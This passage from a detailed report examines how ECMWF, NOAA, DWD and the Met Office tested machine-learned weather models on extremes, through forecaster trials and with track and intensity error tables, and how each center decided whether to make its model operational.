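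Biegert and colleagues also found that all four models carried roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather carried somewhat less. The models differed mostly in calibration, meaning how often each forecast a record compared with how often one occurred. A center can partly correct that afterward with statistics. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had already reported that GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings after the same correction was applied to all the forecasts. But that method fits the correction to the same cases it scores, so it shows what a model could achieve at best.

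Another answer is to use ensembles. A model trained on squared error forecasts the average of many possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts a single outcome, which can reach the extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the two are not directly comparable. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

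Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. For example, every forecast in the physics ensemble for London on 19 July 2022 was too cool three and a half days ahead. Statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16%, about the same as the learned ensembles, but the learned ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. Scores against station measurements gave the same ranking.

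Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's and found that all four did better on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. For heat, they were better by 18–34% at two days and by 2–10% at ten days. Before these results appeared, Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke had said they suspected that probabilistic models would have similar trouble with extrapolation (Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*), which now looks wrong for heat.

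Nearly all of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from days when no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that did not happen. When records did occur, it scored 3% worse than the physics ensemble. Wind results were mixed, and GenCast-mini, the smallest learned model, was 29% worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead.

The choice of truth data matters more for extremes than for ordinary weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. On heat and cold records, the three learned models had lower errors than HRES when scored against ERA5 but higher errors against ECMWF's operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had lower errors against both datasets.

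The case for a physics model is therefore strongest for extreme wind, and for any center that relies on a single forecast from a model trained on squared error. The objections to learned ensembles for heat have largely been answered. None of these studies tested the AIFS, AIGFS or AICON, but the findings on single models probably apply to the AIGFS, which descends from GraphCast, and to AICON, which was also trained on squared error. The three replies also use mainly data from one year, 2022.

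### What a six-month trial can miss

A center cannot count on its own parallel run to settle questions about rare events. An event that happens on average once in ten years at a given place has about a 5% chance of occurring there during a six-month trial.

Even if one model beats the other every time, it takes six events to rule out luck at the 95% level, because the chance that one of two equally good models wins all six is 2/64, or about 3%. Six such events would take about 60 years to occur at one place.

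Faults that are not tied to extreme weather are easier to catch, but a trial can still miss them. If a model runs once a day for six months and a certain fault never appears, the 95% upper limit on the fault's frequency is still about 1.6% of forecasts, or six days a year. The real limit is higher, because this calculation treats every day as independent and weather persists from one day to the next.

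### Ways to add extreme events

The simplest remedy is to pool data from many places. If 1,000 places had independent weather, a six-month trial would contain about 50 once-in-ten-years events. But one heat wave can break records at hundreds of neighboring places on the same day, and those records are closer to one test than to hundreds. Zhang and colleagues note that their count includes the same event at neighboring grid cells. They got the same ranking when they used only the largest record per cell and month, which accounts for repeats in time but not in space. Biegert and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independence.

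Even a full year of global data contains few cases of extreme heat. On their coarse grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues found only 28 cases that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations. They calculated the standard deviation from the yearly highs for each place and month. Some of these cases may belong to the same heat wave.

Using a lower threshold for extremes, such as the hottest 5% of days, gives far more cases, but most of them are only moderately extreme. Learned models have forecast such days well and record-breaking ones poorly, so a good score on moderate extremes does not show that a model can forecast records. Pooling cases from many places can show within months that a model generally makes storms too weak, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would forecast the worst flood in one particular valley.

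Re-forecasting past disasters tests models on hazards that did not occur during a trial. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard set of heat waves, severe freezes, days of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring extreme rain). It compares forecasts with observations where these exist and uses measures suited to each hazard. For heat waves, the measures include the error in the daily minimum temperature, because people suffer more when nights stay hot.

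A set of only disasters would again favor a model that forecasts disasters too often, so McGovern and colleagues added marginal heat, freeze and thunderstorm events. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) tests whether wind, temperature and moisture are physically consistent with each other in forecasts of extreme events.

Case studies have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues note in conference slides that learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heat wave of the same year. ECMWF reports two successes from early 2025. The AIFS predicted a record-breaking snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, and both models forecast extreme rain in Queensland, Australia, where some areas received more than 1,000 mm in a week. Both events came after the AIFS's training data ended, so they are fair tests, but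 ECMWF chose which cases to show.

The main weakness of re-forecasts is that the test cases may overlap with the model's training data. McGovern and colleagues took their cases from 2020 to 2024 because developers often leave those years out of training. But ECMWF trained the first operational AIFS on data up to 2022, so the cases from 2020 to 2022 are not independent tests of that model. A learned model may do well on a disaster that was in its training data and fail on the next one of the same kind. This is less of a problem for physics models, although their developers also tune them on past weather.

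The most direct test of extrapolation is to remove a whole class of events from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it can forecast those events. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. The test has to remove similar events from every region, because a record in one region may be ordinary weather in another. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

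Such experiments are practical for a center that trains its own model, since a full training run of AIFS version 1.1 took about three days. They can show whether a model design handles weather unlike any in its training data, but they cannot validate the center's operational model, which has different parameters and was trained on the events that the experiment left out.

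## How forecasters judged the models in daily use

Most scores check one variable at a time and catch only the faults that someone thought to measure, whereas a forecaster looks at the whole map. In *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), an interview study, one interviewee describes learned-model output "where it's 80 degrees and two feet of snow". Separate temperature and snow scores would each record an error but would not show that the two forecasts contradict each other. AICON's false rain on coasts is also much easier to see on a map than in a score. Weather centers therefore have forecasters work with a candidate model for weeks or months while scoring continues.

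### NOAA's Model Evaluation Group

NOAA has had a permanent team for this work since 2012. According to the Environmental Modeling Center's *Model Evaluation Group (MEG)*, the group supplements statistics with its own judgment of how well a model handles weather patterns and the conditions people notice, such as temperature and rain. It meets most Thursdays. Its presentations cover recent severe weather, models in parallel runs, systematic errors, and other behavior that developers should document or fix. People can join by phone, and the group takes comments from Weather Service regions, national centers and outside partners.

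The group also leads official evaluations of new versions of NOAA's physics models. For version 16 of the GFS, in August and September 2020, it examined about a year and a half of re-forecast scores and 50 case studies. For version 12 of the GEFS, a few months earlier, it used two and a half years of scores and 45 case studies. One strength it found in the new GFS was a better temperature profile in shallow layers of cold air. These layers can determine whether rain freezes on the roads, but they are too thin to affect a score for temperature 1.5 km up.

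Field offices have a formal say as well, through recommendations like those they gave on the HREF upgrade in 2020.

The group's case studies include poor forecasts by models and at least one misjudgment by forecasters. On 3 October 2016, when Hurricane Matthew was south of Cuba, the track it later took was outside the range of the GEFS ensemble's forecasts, while ECMWF's ensemble better captured the chance of a track close to Florida. In January 2017, NOAA's Storm Prediction Center forecast a high risk of tornadoes over southern Georgia and northern Florida. The HRRR, a fine-grid physics model, kept the strongest storm rotation in Georgia, where the tornadoes occurred. The group suggests that the model may have captured limiting factors that the forecasters could not detect.

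Case studies chosen because the weather was severe leave out most false alarms, as does scoring only record-breaking days. The Florida case is useful because it includes a false alarm. Fifty cases are enough to identify types of fault and look for their causes, but too few to rank two models of similar skill.

### DWD's almost daily comparison

From September 2025 until AICON became official, DWD's forecasters compared it with ICON and other models almost every day. Göcke and colleagues describe the method only briefly. The forecasters looked at rain, temperature, wind and sea-level pressure, mainly over Germany and central Europe and up to three days ahead, and at selected weather events.

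The forecasters generally found AICON's forecasts very similar in quality to ICON's and useful in daily work. They judged the two models equal on the position and amount of rain. AICON often reproduced local rain maxima, including those caused by mountains, though it sometimes exaggerated the influence of the terrain. It handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms. In a few extreme situations it forecast too little rain at the peak, as did other models in the comparison. The forecasters also noticed that AICON's fields were smoother and its extremes weak.

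DWD has published no numbers from this exercise. Göcke and colleagues say they left out a detailed account because the forecasters applied no objective, quantitative measures. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the forecasters preferred AICON, how much they disagreed with one another, or how many extreme situations "a few" refers to.

Several of the findings are still credible because other evidence supports them. Rain gauges also showed the two models to be about equal on rain, and the spectra confirm the smoother fields. The remarks on terrain and fronts are newer information. Forecasters are well placed to notice such things, but the remarks rest only on impressions from autumn to early spring, when Germany has few thunderstorms.

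The exercise is weaker as a test of which model is better. The forecasters knew which model produced each forecast. One of DWD's stated goals was to give them time to build trust in the new kind of model, which is reasonable but different from finding out whether the model deserves trust. The account also comes from AICON's developers rather than the forecasting department.

Göcke and colleagues say that the forecasters' evaluation validates the decision to leave out multi-step training. That seems too strong, because they report no comparison in which forecasters saw AICON with and without that training. The forecasters might have judged the model just as favorably with it.

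A daily tally of which model the forecasters found more useful would have helped. Over 150 days, if the days were independent, a preference for one model on 88 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. Hiding which model was which would have been harder, because forecasters could often have recognised AICON by its smooth maps.

### Run-to-run consistency and the flip-flop index

Forecasters also care about how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. A model that forecasts a storm for Saturday, drops it in the next run and brings it back in the one after is hard to use, even if its average error is low. Griffiths and colleagues report in *Flip-Flop Index* (2019) that forecasters hesitate to change a forecast if they think they may have to change it back, and are reluctant to use automated guidance that seems unstable.

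Their index measures this behavior for a series of forecasts of the same event. It adds up the sizes of all the changes, subtracts the range (the highest forecast minus the lowest), and divides by the number of forecasts minus two:

flip-flop index = (sum of changes − range) / (n − 2)

The tutorial *Flip-Flop Index* for scores, a software library for checking forecasts, has an example with seven daily forecasts of one day's temperature.

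| Days before the event | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Sum of changes | Range | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy forecast (degrees) | 28 | 25 | 26 | 20 | 18 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Steady forecast (degrees) | 28 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Both series start at 28 degrees and end at 21. The steady one only moves down, so its changes add up to its range and its index is zero. The index therefore rises only when a series reverses direction.

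The formula does not include the observed temperature, so, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, a series can look stable on this index while it drifts steadily away from the truth. Göcke and colleagues describe a version that counts a change only if it takes the forecast further from the eventual analysis.

They calculated the index for AICON and ICON at surface stations in April 2026, for wind speed, humidity, surface pressure and rain. AICON's index was significantly lower for every variable and lead time, in both the tropics and the northern extratropics. ECMWF found a smaller difference in the same direction. Plumridge and Haiden report that AIFS Single's forecasts of 500 hPa height are about 15% less jumpy than those of the IFS, though the two models differ little in this respect up to day 3. The average of ECMWF's physics ensemble is steadier than either.

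### Whether a steadier forecast deserves more trust

Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters may find a consistent model more trustworthy. Such a model is probably easier to use, but the evidence that it is also more often right is weak. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier research on the ECMWF and Met Office ensembles in which jumpiness and error were only weakly correlated.

A forecaster who took steadiness as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the wrong model on surface pressure. AICON's pressure forecasts were steadier than ICON's in April, but they had larger errors beyond about day 2 in the year to February 2026.

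Smoothing may explain part of the lower index. The index has the same unit as the forecast, so it shrinks when a model's forecasts vary less. Moving every value in the jumpy series halfway toward the average would lower the index from 1.8 to 0.9, although the forecast would still rise and fall on the same days. AICON's fields are smoother than ICON's, so smoothing could account for some of its advantage on wind. Göcke and colleagues do not separate the effect of smoothing from that of steadier forecasts.

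Perfect steadiness would not be ideal either. If a forecast already makes full use of the available observations, the next batch should be about as likely to raise it as to lower it. A run of seven such forecasts contains six changes, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 in 64). A model whose index is usually near zero would be responding too slowly to new information. Jumps can also be a useful sign that the situation is uncertain.

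The US National Hurricane Center issues the official cyclone forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its forecasters prefer to adjust a track gradually, even at some loss of accuracy, because evacuations are expensive to order and confusing to reverse. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's review of the 2025 season, compares errors and run-to-run changes for four- and five-day track forecasts from 2023 to 2025. The official forecasts were more accurate and more consistent than the American, European and British physics models. One blend of several models matched or slightly beat the official forecasts on accuracy but changed more between runs.

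### Google DeepMind's cyclone model in the 2025 season

The Hurricane Center first used learned models in real-time operations during the 2025 season. The most successful was a cyclone model that Google DeepMind developed with the center and introduced in June. Google DeepMind trained it on global weather data and about 45 years of cyclone records, the Miami television station WPLG Local 10 reported in *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The cyclone records probably help explain why the model did not have learned models' usual weakness in forecasting storm intensity.

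In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the National Hurricane Center tested the new models with its partners before using any of them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them during the season as one source of guidance among many.

Cangialosi and colleagues scored the average of the DeepMind ensemble against the official forecast and the physics models. They used only forecast times when every model in the comparison was available. Many model runs finish after the official forecast is due, so the center takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. The scores apply to this adjusted form, which is the one forecasters had available. Average track errors are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

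| Track error, 2025 | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic: DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic: IFS | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Atlantic: GFS | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
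| Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: IFS | 21.1 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
| Eastern Pacific: GFS | 19.1 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

In the Atlantic, the DeepMind model's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, which Cangialosi and colleagues call slightly better, but 3% larger at five days. The GFS's five-day error there was more than twice the DeepMind model's. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind model matched the official forecast for the first day and was 27% better at four days, in a season when the official forecasts set accuracy records.

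The intensity errors, in knots, are less one-sided. HAFS-A is a NOAA physics model built for hurricanes.

| Intensity error, 2025 | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic: DeepMind | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Atlantic: HAFS-A | 7.2 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
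| Atlantic: GFS | 8.2 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 5.4 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Eastern Pacific: HAFS-A | 7.0 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Eastern Pacific: GFS | 7.5 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 18.5 |

The DeepMind model roughly matched the official intensity forecast in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time, and HAFS-A was the best model at four and five days.

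These samples are small. The center issues a forecast every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison amount to about two weeks of starting times, and the 49 in the eastern Pacific to about 12 days. The comparison also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the DeepMind model was not yet available.

Forecasters could see the DeepMind model's output as they wrote the official forecast, so the two are not independent. The results therefore cannot show how well the forecasters would have done without the model.

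Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast is more skillful and consistent than any individual model, but the center's own figures for track in 2025 contradict this at most lead times. He says the center does not like to judge a new tool by one storm, but he singles out Hurricane Melissa, whose likely track and intensity the learned models settled on early. In slides on the season, NOAA rates the DeepMind model's track forecasts for Melissa as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones, and well ahead of every other individual model's. Hogsett says the traditional models did better in other cases.

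### Preliminary results for 2026

The center published its 2025 review at the end of March 2026, so its 2026 review is probably some months away. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. They cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together, up to 6 September. The DeepMind model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model, and at five days it was as much as 30% better than the official forecast. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones. The best intensity guidance was HCCA, a blend that weights models by their past performance and tries to correct their biases.

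A model with smaller errors can still produce less steady forecasts, as happened with Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in early September. The DeepMind model had substantially lower track errors than the official forecast, but its forecasts for the storm's closest approach jumped back and forth before settling on an eastward shift. The official forecast moved east gradually, and Franklin thought it had homed in on the track sooner and with steadier timing.

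Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). It struck the Florida Panhandle on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by the company HurriLab that used a score related to the CRPS and suited to storm positions. The DeepMind ensembles scored best, followed by AIFS ENS and AIGEFS, with the physics ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA well behind. The physics ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late.

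The DeepMind model clearly won, but the analysis covers a single storm. Hogsett founded HurriLab after leaving the Hurricane Center, where he had led the introduction of the learned models, so the analysis does not come from a disinterested party. The DeepMind model's success is also weak evidence about other learned models. WPLG Local 10 reported that ECMWF's learned model was worse than simple climatology at forecasting intensity in 2025.

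### How ECMWF teaches forecasters to use the AIFS

In November 2025, nine months after AIFS Single became operational, ECMWF held three webinars for operational forecasters. The first explained the models and how to get their output, the second covered known issues and verification, and the third worked through case studies.

In the second presentation, Plumridge and Haiden put maps of the same five-day forecast from the IFS and the AIFS side by side. The IFS map has more detail and more realistic structures, but they ask whether the extra detail adds information. They advise forecasters to look at yes-or-no scores for events, and to check activity and spectra as well as average error. They warn that learned forecasts lack some of the physical consistency of the IFS, and that their performance on extremes depends on the variable.

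According to one pair of slides, AIFS ENS improved the skill score for two-meter temperature by about 15% over the physics ensemble from July to October 2025. That is a gain of about 5 points on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 100 (a perfect forecast). For 24-hour rain, the same 15% is about 3 points. A forecaster who heard only the relative figure could easily expect too much from the new model on any given day.

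ECMWF collects feedback through the webinars, a user forum and a support portal. It also planned a forum thread for users to propose variables for later versions. In the slides, ECMWF says it would like to understand better how forecasters use the learned models. The comments it receives through these channels come from people who choose to write, so they are more useful for finding faults than for learning how most forecasters work.

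### Whether forecasters rely on learned models too much or too little

How much forecasters rely on machine-learned guidance seems to be largely unmeasured. DWD, ECMWF and the Hurricane Center have published evidence on how good the forecasts are, but not on how much weight forecasters give them. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* finds a new tolerance for outputs that people once took as signs of fundamental model failure. This tolerance could be sensible, if a forecaster uses a model's temperature forecast and ignores its impossible snow, or it could be the beginning of over-reliance, and interviews about attitudes cannot show which.

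The Hurricane Center's figures give indirect evidence of how forecasters judged the DeepMind model. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, forecasters would have cut their four-day track error by about a quarter if they had copied the model's track forecasts. They may have relied on it too little, but they had no earlier season of results to justify that much trust. Copying its intensity forecasts would have made theirs worse. By 2026 they had a season of results, and the official track forecast still trailed the model's by up to 30%.

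Isaias fits the same pattern. On 7 October, two days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, but the new track still lay west of both the DeepMind average and HCCA (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, close to where the DeepMind model had put it. The center deliberately adjusts its track gradually, which accounts for part of such a gap. How much of the gap reflects doubt about the model is unknown.

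Over-reliance would be harder to see, because it does damage only when the model is wrong and the forecaster follows it anyway, and those cases are hard to spot in season averages. The center archives its own forecasts and the models', so it could find cases where the DeepMind model did much worse than the physics models and check how far the official forecast had moved toward the DeepMind forecast.

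## How each center decided to make its model operational

After months of scores and forecasters' comments, each center had to decide whether it knew enough to make its learned model an official product. ECMWF, NOAA and DWD decided to go ahead between February 2025 and March 2026, while the Met Office has kept FastNet experimental.

The decisions carried different risks. ECMWF leaves public warnings to the national weather services, which can choose whether to use its model, whereas DWD issues warnings itself and bases them partly on AICON's forecasts.

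### ECMWF's single forecast

ECMWF made AIFS Single operational on 25 February 2025 after publishing live AIFS forecasts for 16 months, although it changed the version on launch day. In the announcement, Florian Pappenberger, ECMWF's director of forecasts and services, understated the length of this trial, saying AIFS had been "an experimental model for some months" while the centre improved it with its member states and other users.

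ECMWF said it made AIFS operational because the model did better than physics models on many measures, ran faster, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Part of the energy saving presumably comes from the AIFS grid of about 28 km, which has roughly a tenth as many cells as the 9 km grid of ECMWF's physics model, the IFS. ECMWF also pointed to users such as renewable energy companies that need forecasts of sunshine and of wind at turbine height.

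Pinnington and colleagues added a case study of the snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast on 21 January 2025. They put its return period at roughly 100 years and say that such events give confidence that the model has learned some atmospheric physics rather than merely reproducing its training data. The storm came five weeks before the launch, so it is evidence from the trial, although they present it as an example of operational performance.

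The main fault ECMWF accepted in AIFS Single was that it struggles with small-scale extremes. Pinnington and colleagues attribute this to training on squared error and say that the ensemble version would take the first steps toward fixing it. ECMWF launched AIFS Single knowing that it would address the fault in this separate product, which was then about four months away.

What forecasters contributed before the launch is less clear. Pappenberger credited member states with helping to refine the model, but Pinnington and colleagues wrote that ECMWF could "now begin to understand" how the model performed on individual events, using feedback from forecasters. Both statements could be true if the early feedback was mostly about what the model should produce, such as extra variables. Either way, ECMWF seems to have relied mainly on scores.

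ECMWF did not say in its announcement who approved making its machine-learned model operational. The directors probably did, since they decide on new cycles of the physics model, with advice from a working group. Member-state representatives on ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee review its results. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, they welcomed the improvements in that year's annual evaluation, but the evaluation is a general review of forecasts already in use.

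Pappenberger called the AIFS and the IFS complementary and left it to users to decide which suited their needs. This approach means ECMWF needs less evidence, because users lose nothing by ignoring an additional forecast. But it also passes part of the evaluation on to 35 member and cooperating states, some with far fewer specialists than others. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ML forecast* describes meetings, started since then, at which ECMWF's evaluation experts and experts from these states compare methods for testing learned models. The meetings are informal exchanges of experience and do not set a common standard.

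### ECMWF's ensemble

AIFS ENS followed on 1 July 2025. Pinnington and colleagues had named summer 2025 as the target before ECMWF finished the work. ECMWF again cited better scores than the physics ensemble on many measures, and said the learned ensemble could produce forecasts more than ten times faster. It did not state how long the ensemble had run live beforehand.

ECMWF was more explicit about limits this time, saying that the physics ensemble "remains indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system, such as the ocean. It also accepted the weaker scores that its scorecard showed high in the atmosphere.

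### NOAA's three models

NOAA began its live trial in May 2025, according to the *Change Log* for Project EAGLE, the agency's program for demonstrating AI forecast models in near-real time. The program ran Global-EAGLE-Solo, which produced a single forecast, and Global-EAGLE-Ensemble, which produced 31. Frolov and colleagues said that NOAA would monitor both live and compare them with its other models. On 17 December 2025, about seven months after the trial began, NOAA made AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS operational.

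The systems in the demonstration differed from the ones NOAA launched. The demonstration ran twice a day, while AIGFS runs four times a day. The demonstration did not include HGEFS, although NOAA could calculate that hybrid by pooling forecasts it already had. The largest difference was that NOAA had trained the Solo model from scratch on its own analyses, but made AIGFS by continuing to train Google DeepMind's GraphCast, as it had done for the ensemble.

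NOAA's choice of training method may have affected the error in cyclone intensity that it accepted. Frolov and colleagues compared the two methods on Atlantic cyclones. Both models forecast storm tracks better than the GFS and made storms weaker than the GFS did, but the one trained from scratch had a smaller intensity bias. NOAA seems to have launched a model built with the other method. It may have had good reasons, since the model has to forecast much more than cyclone intensity, but it did not give them when it announced the launch.

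NOAA knew about the weakness well before the launch because Wang and colleagues had reported it in October. In its December release, which WeatherNation reprinted, NOAA acknowledged this weakness, the hybrid's problems forecasting hurricane intensity, and the narrow range of outcomes from AIGEFS.

The timing limited the harm in the Atlantic, where the hurricane season runs from June through November, but NOAA did not mention this as a reason. The repair came with version 1.1 on 27 July 2026, about eight weeks into the next season.

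The Change Log's December 2025 entry lists a new training target in version 1.0 that made intensity forecasts comparable to those of the GFS. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) instead lists the same kind of target as a new feature of version 1.1. The notice agrees with the December release, so the log entry is probably wrong about what NOAA launched.

Neil Jacobs, the NOAA administrator, justified the launch by saying that the models improved accuracy "for large-scale weather and tropical tracks" and reached forecasters faster and at a lower computing cost. He did not claim an improvement in forecasts of cyclone intensity. NOAA did not say who had approved the launch. The director's office at NCEP approved a 2020 upgrade to one of NOAA's physics ensembles.

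NOAA's evaluation by forecasters is also hard to trace. Wang and colleagues expected a fuller review of the scores at a meeting of the Model Evaluation Group within a few weeks, which would have been shortly before the launch. The December release contains nothing about that review. The same group worked through 50 case studies when it evaluated version 16 of the GFS.

### How much notice NOAA gave

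LuckGrib's *AI GFS*, a page from an app that supplies weather data to sailors, lists Service Change Notice 25-89 as the official announcement of AIGFS and dates the rollout to mid-December. The National Weather Service issued notice 25-80 on 18 November. If it numbers its notices in order, it issued 25-89 on or after that date, and users had less than 30 days to prepare.

AI CERTs' *NOAA's AI Weather Models Redefine Global Forecasting* gives 9 December as the start of a "brief evaluation window" and 12:00 UTC on 17 December as the time the models became operational. AI CERTs sells professional certificates and cites no source for the opening date. Its article also describes NOAA's gain of 18 to 24 hours as a gain over the GFS, but NOAA was comparing two ensembles. The eight-day window is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

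Even if the dates are right, the eight days between 9 December and the launch on 17 December were too few to judge the models' skill, because a 16-day forecast started on 9 December would have run until 25 December. Users could have checked only that their software read the new files. The models themselves were tested in the demonstration that had been running since May.

NOAA gives users of its physics models more time. In the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-29* (2026), the agency asked for comments from 15 April to 15 May on version 17 of the GFS, which it hoped to introduce in October. It promised to consider the comments before deciding whether to proceed, and to give 30 days' notice if it went ahead. It had also invited comments for a month on a much smaller GFS upgrade in the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 25-23* (2025). In the National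 Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 25-80* (2025), it gave 30 days' notice of an entirely new set of aviation forecasts, due one day after the AI models.

Part of the difference is reasonable, because the GFS upgrade changes file names and removes products that people already use, whereas AIGFS was an addition and could not break existing systems. That reason does not apply to later versions of AIGFS. The agency sent the notice for version 1.1 about seven hours after the start time of the first forecast it covered.

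Outside users also had to wait six months after the launch for NOAA's scores. The National Weather Service added pages for the three models to its public verification site on 17 June 2026 (*Service Change Notice 26-60*, 2026). Before then, anyone could download the forecasts and score them, but few users have the time or the software to do it.

### DWD's two steps

DWD made separate engineering and meteorological decisions about AICON. It began running the model around the clock on 2 September 2025, its forecasters compared it with ICON over the following months, and DWD made it official on 2 March 2026.

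According to Göcke and colleagues, DWD set three conditions for the second step. AICON had to meet DWD's quality standards and add value to the existing forecasts, as measured by scores against observations. Forecasters had to confirm the benefit in daily work, and the model had to run reliably for several months in the production environment. DWD considered the forecasters' confirmation essential because fire services, the federal disaster relief agency, aviation and energy companies, among others, depend on its forecasts.

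DWD appears to have kept the same version throughout. Göcke and colleagues base their year of scores on the version that began technical operations in September and mention no replacement before March. The live record and the forecasters' impressions therefore apply to the model that DWD made official, which is not the case for ECMWF's and NOAA's single forecasts.

Göcke and colleagues write that AICON could become fully operational once the scores and the forecasters had confirmed its benefit, but they do not name the person or committee who judged it ready. The federal transport minister, Patrick Schnieder, launched AICON, but the launch does not show who made that judgment.

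By March 2026 DWD had seen that AICON forecast surface pressure less accurately than ICON beyond about the second day and tended to underestimate strong winds. The wind error matters more for warnings, but DWD could accept it because forecasters still had ICON and because a forecaster decides on each warning.

DWD may not have known about two other faults when it decided. AICON underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku, but that storm came in April, after the decision. Göcke and colleagues do not say when the false rain on coasts was discovered, and the forecasters' checks were unlikely to catch it.

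### The Met Office's decision to wait

The Met Office runs FastNet every day alongside its Global Model but has not offered it as an operational product. FastNet's model card rules out using the present version for operational forecasting or public warnings. The main scientific reason, which FastNet's developers gave in 2025, was that the model needed more testing on forecasts that start from operational analyses.

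FastNet's grid of about 100 km is another obstacle. It is more than three times as coarse as the AIFS grid and far too coarse to show most of the weather that leads to warnings in Britain. The next version will be based on Anemoi, so the current daily runs will be of little use in evaluating it, and it will need its own trial.

The Met Office could also use the hybrid it contributed to WP-MIP. This could give the center some of a learned model's accuracy while its forecasters continue to work with a physics model's output.

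### The decisions compared

| | Trial before the decision | Evidence | Approver | Known faults | Physics model afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single (ECMWF) | 16 months live, mostly with an older version | Scores against the IFS, comments from users | Not named | Weak small-scale extremes | IFS runs beside it |
| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | Length of live trial not stated | Scores against the physics ensemble | Not named | Coarser grid, weaker scores high in the atmosphere | Physics ensemble runs beside it |
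| AIGFS, AIGEFS, HGEFS (NOAA) | About 7 months of demonstrations, with a differently trained single model | Scores against the GFS and GEFS, with a group review planned | Not named | Weaker cyclone intensity, too narrow a range of outcomes in AIGEFS | GFS and GEFS continue, and GEFS supplies half of HGEFS |
| AICON (DWD) | 6 months live around the clock, after 6 months of re-forecasts | Scores against ICON, almost daily comparison by forecasters | Not named, launched by the transport minister | Weak strong winds, poorer surface pressure | ICON runs beside it |
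| FastNet (Met Office) | Still running | Daily comparison with the Global Model, published late | No decision yet | Coarse grid, few tests from operational analyses | Global Model remains the operational model |

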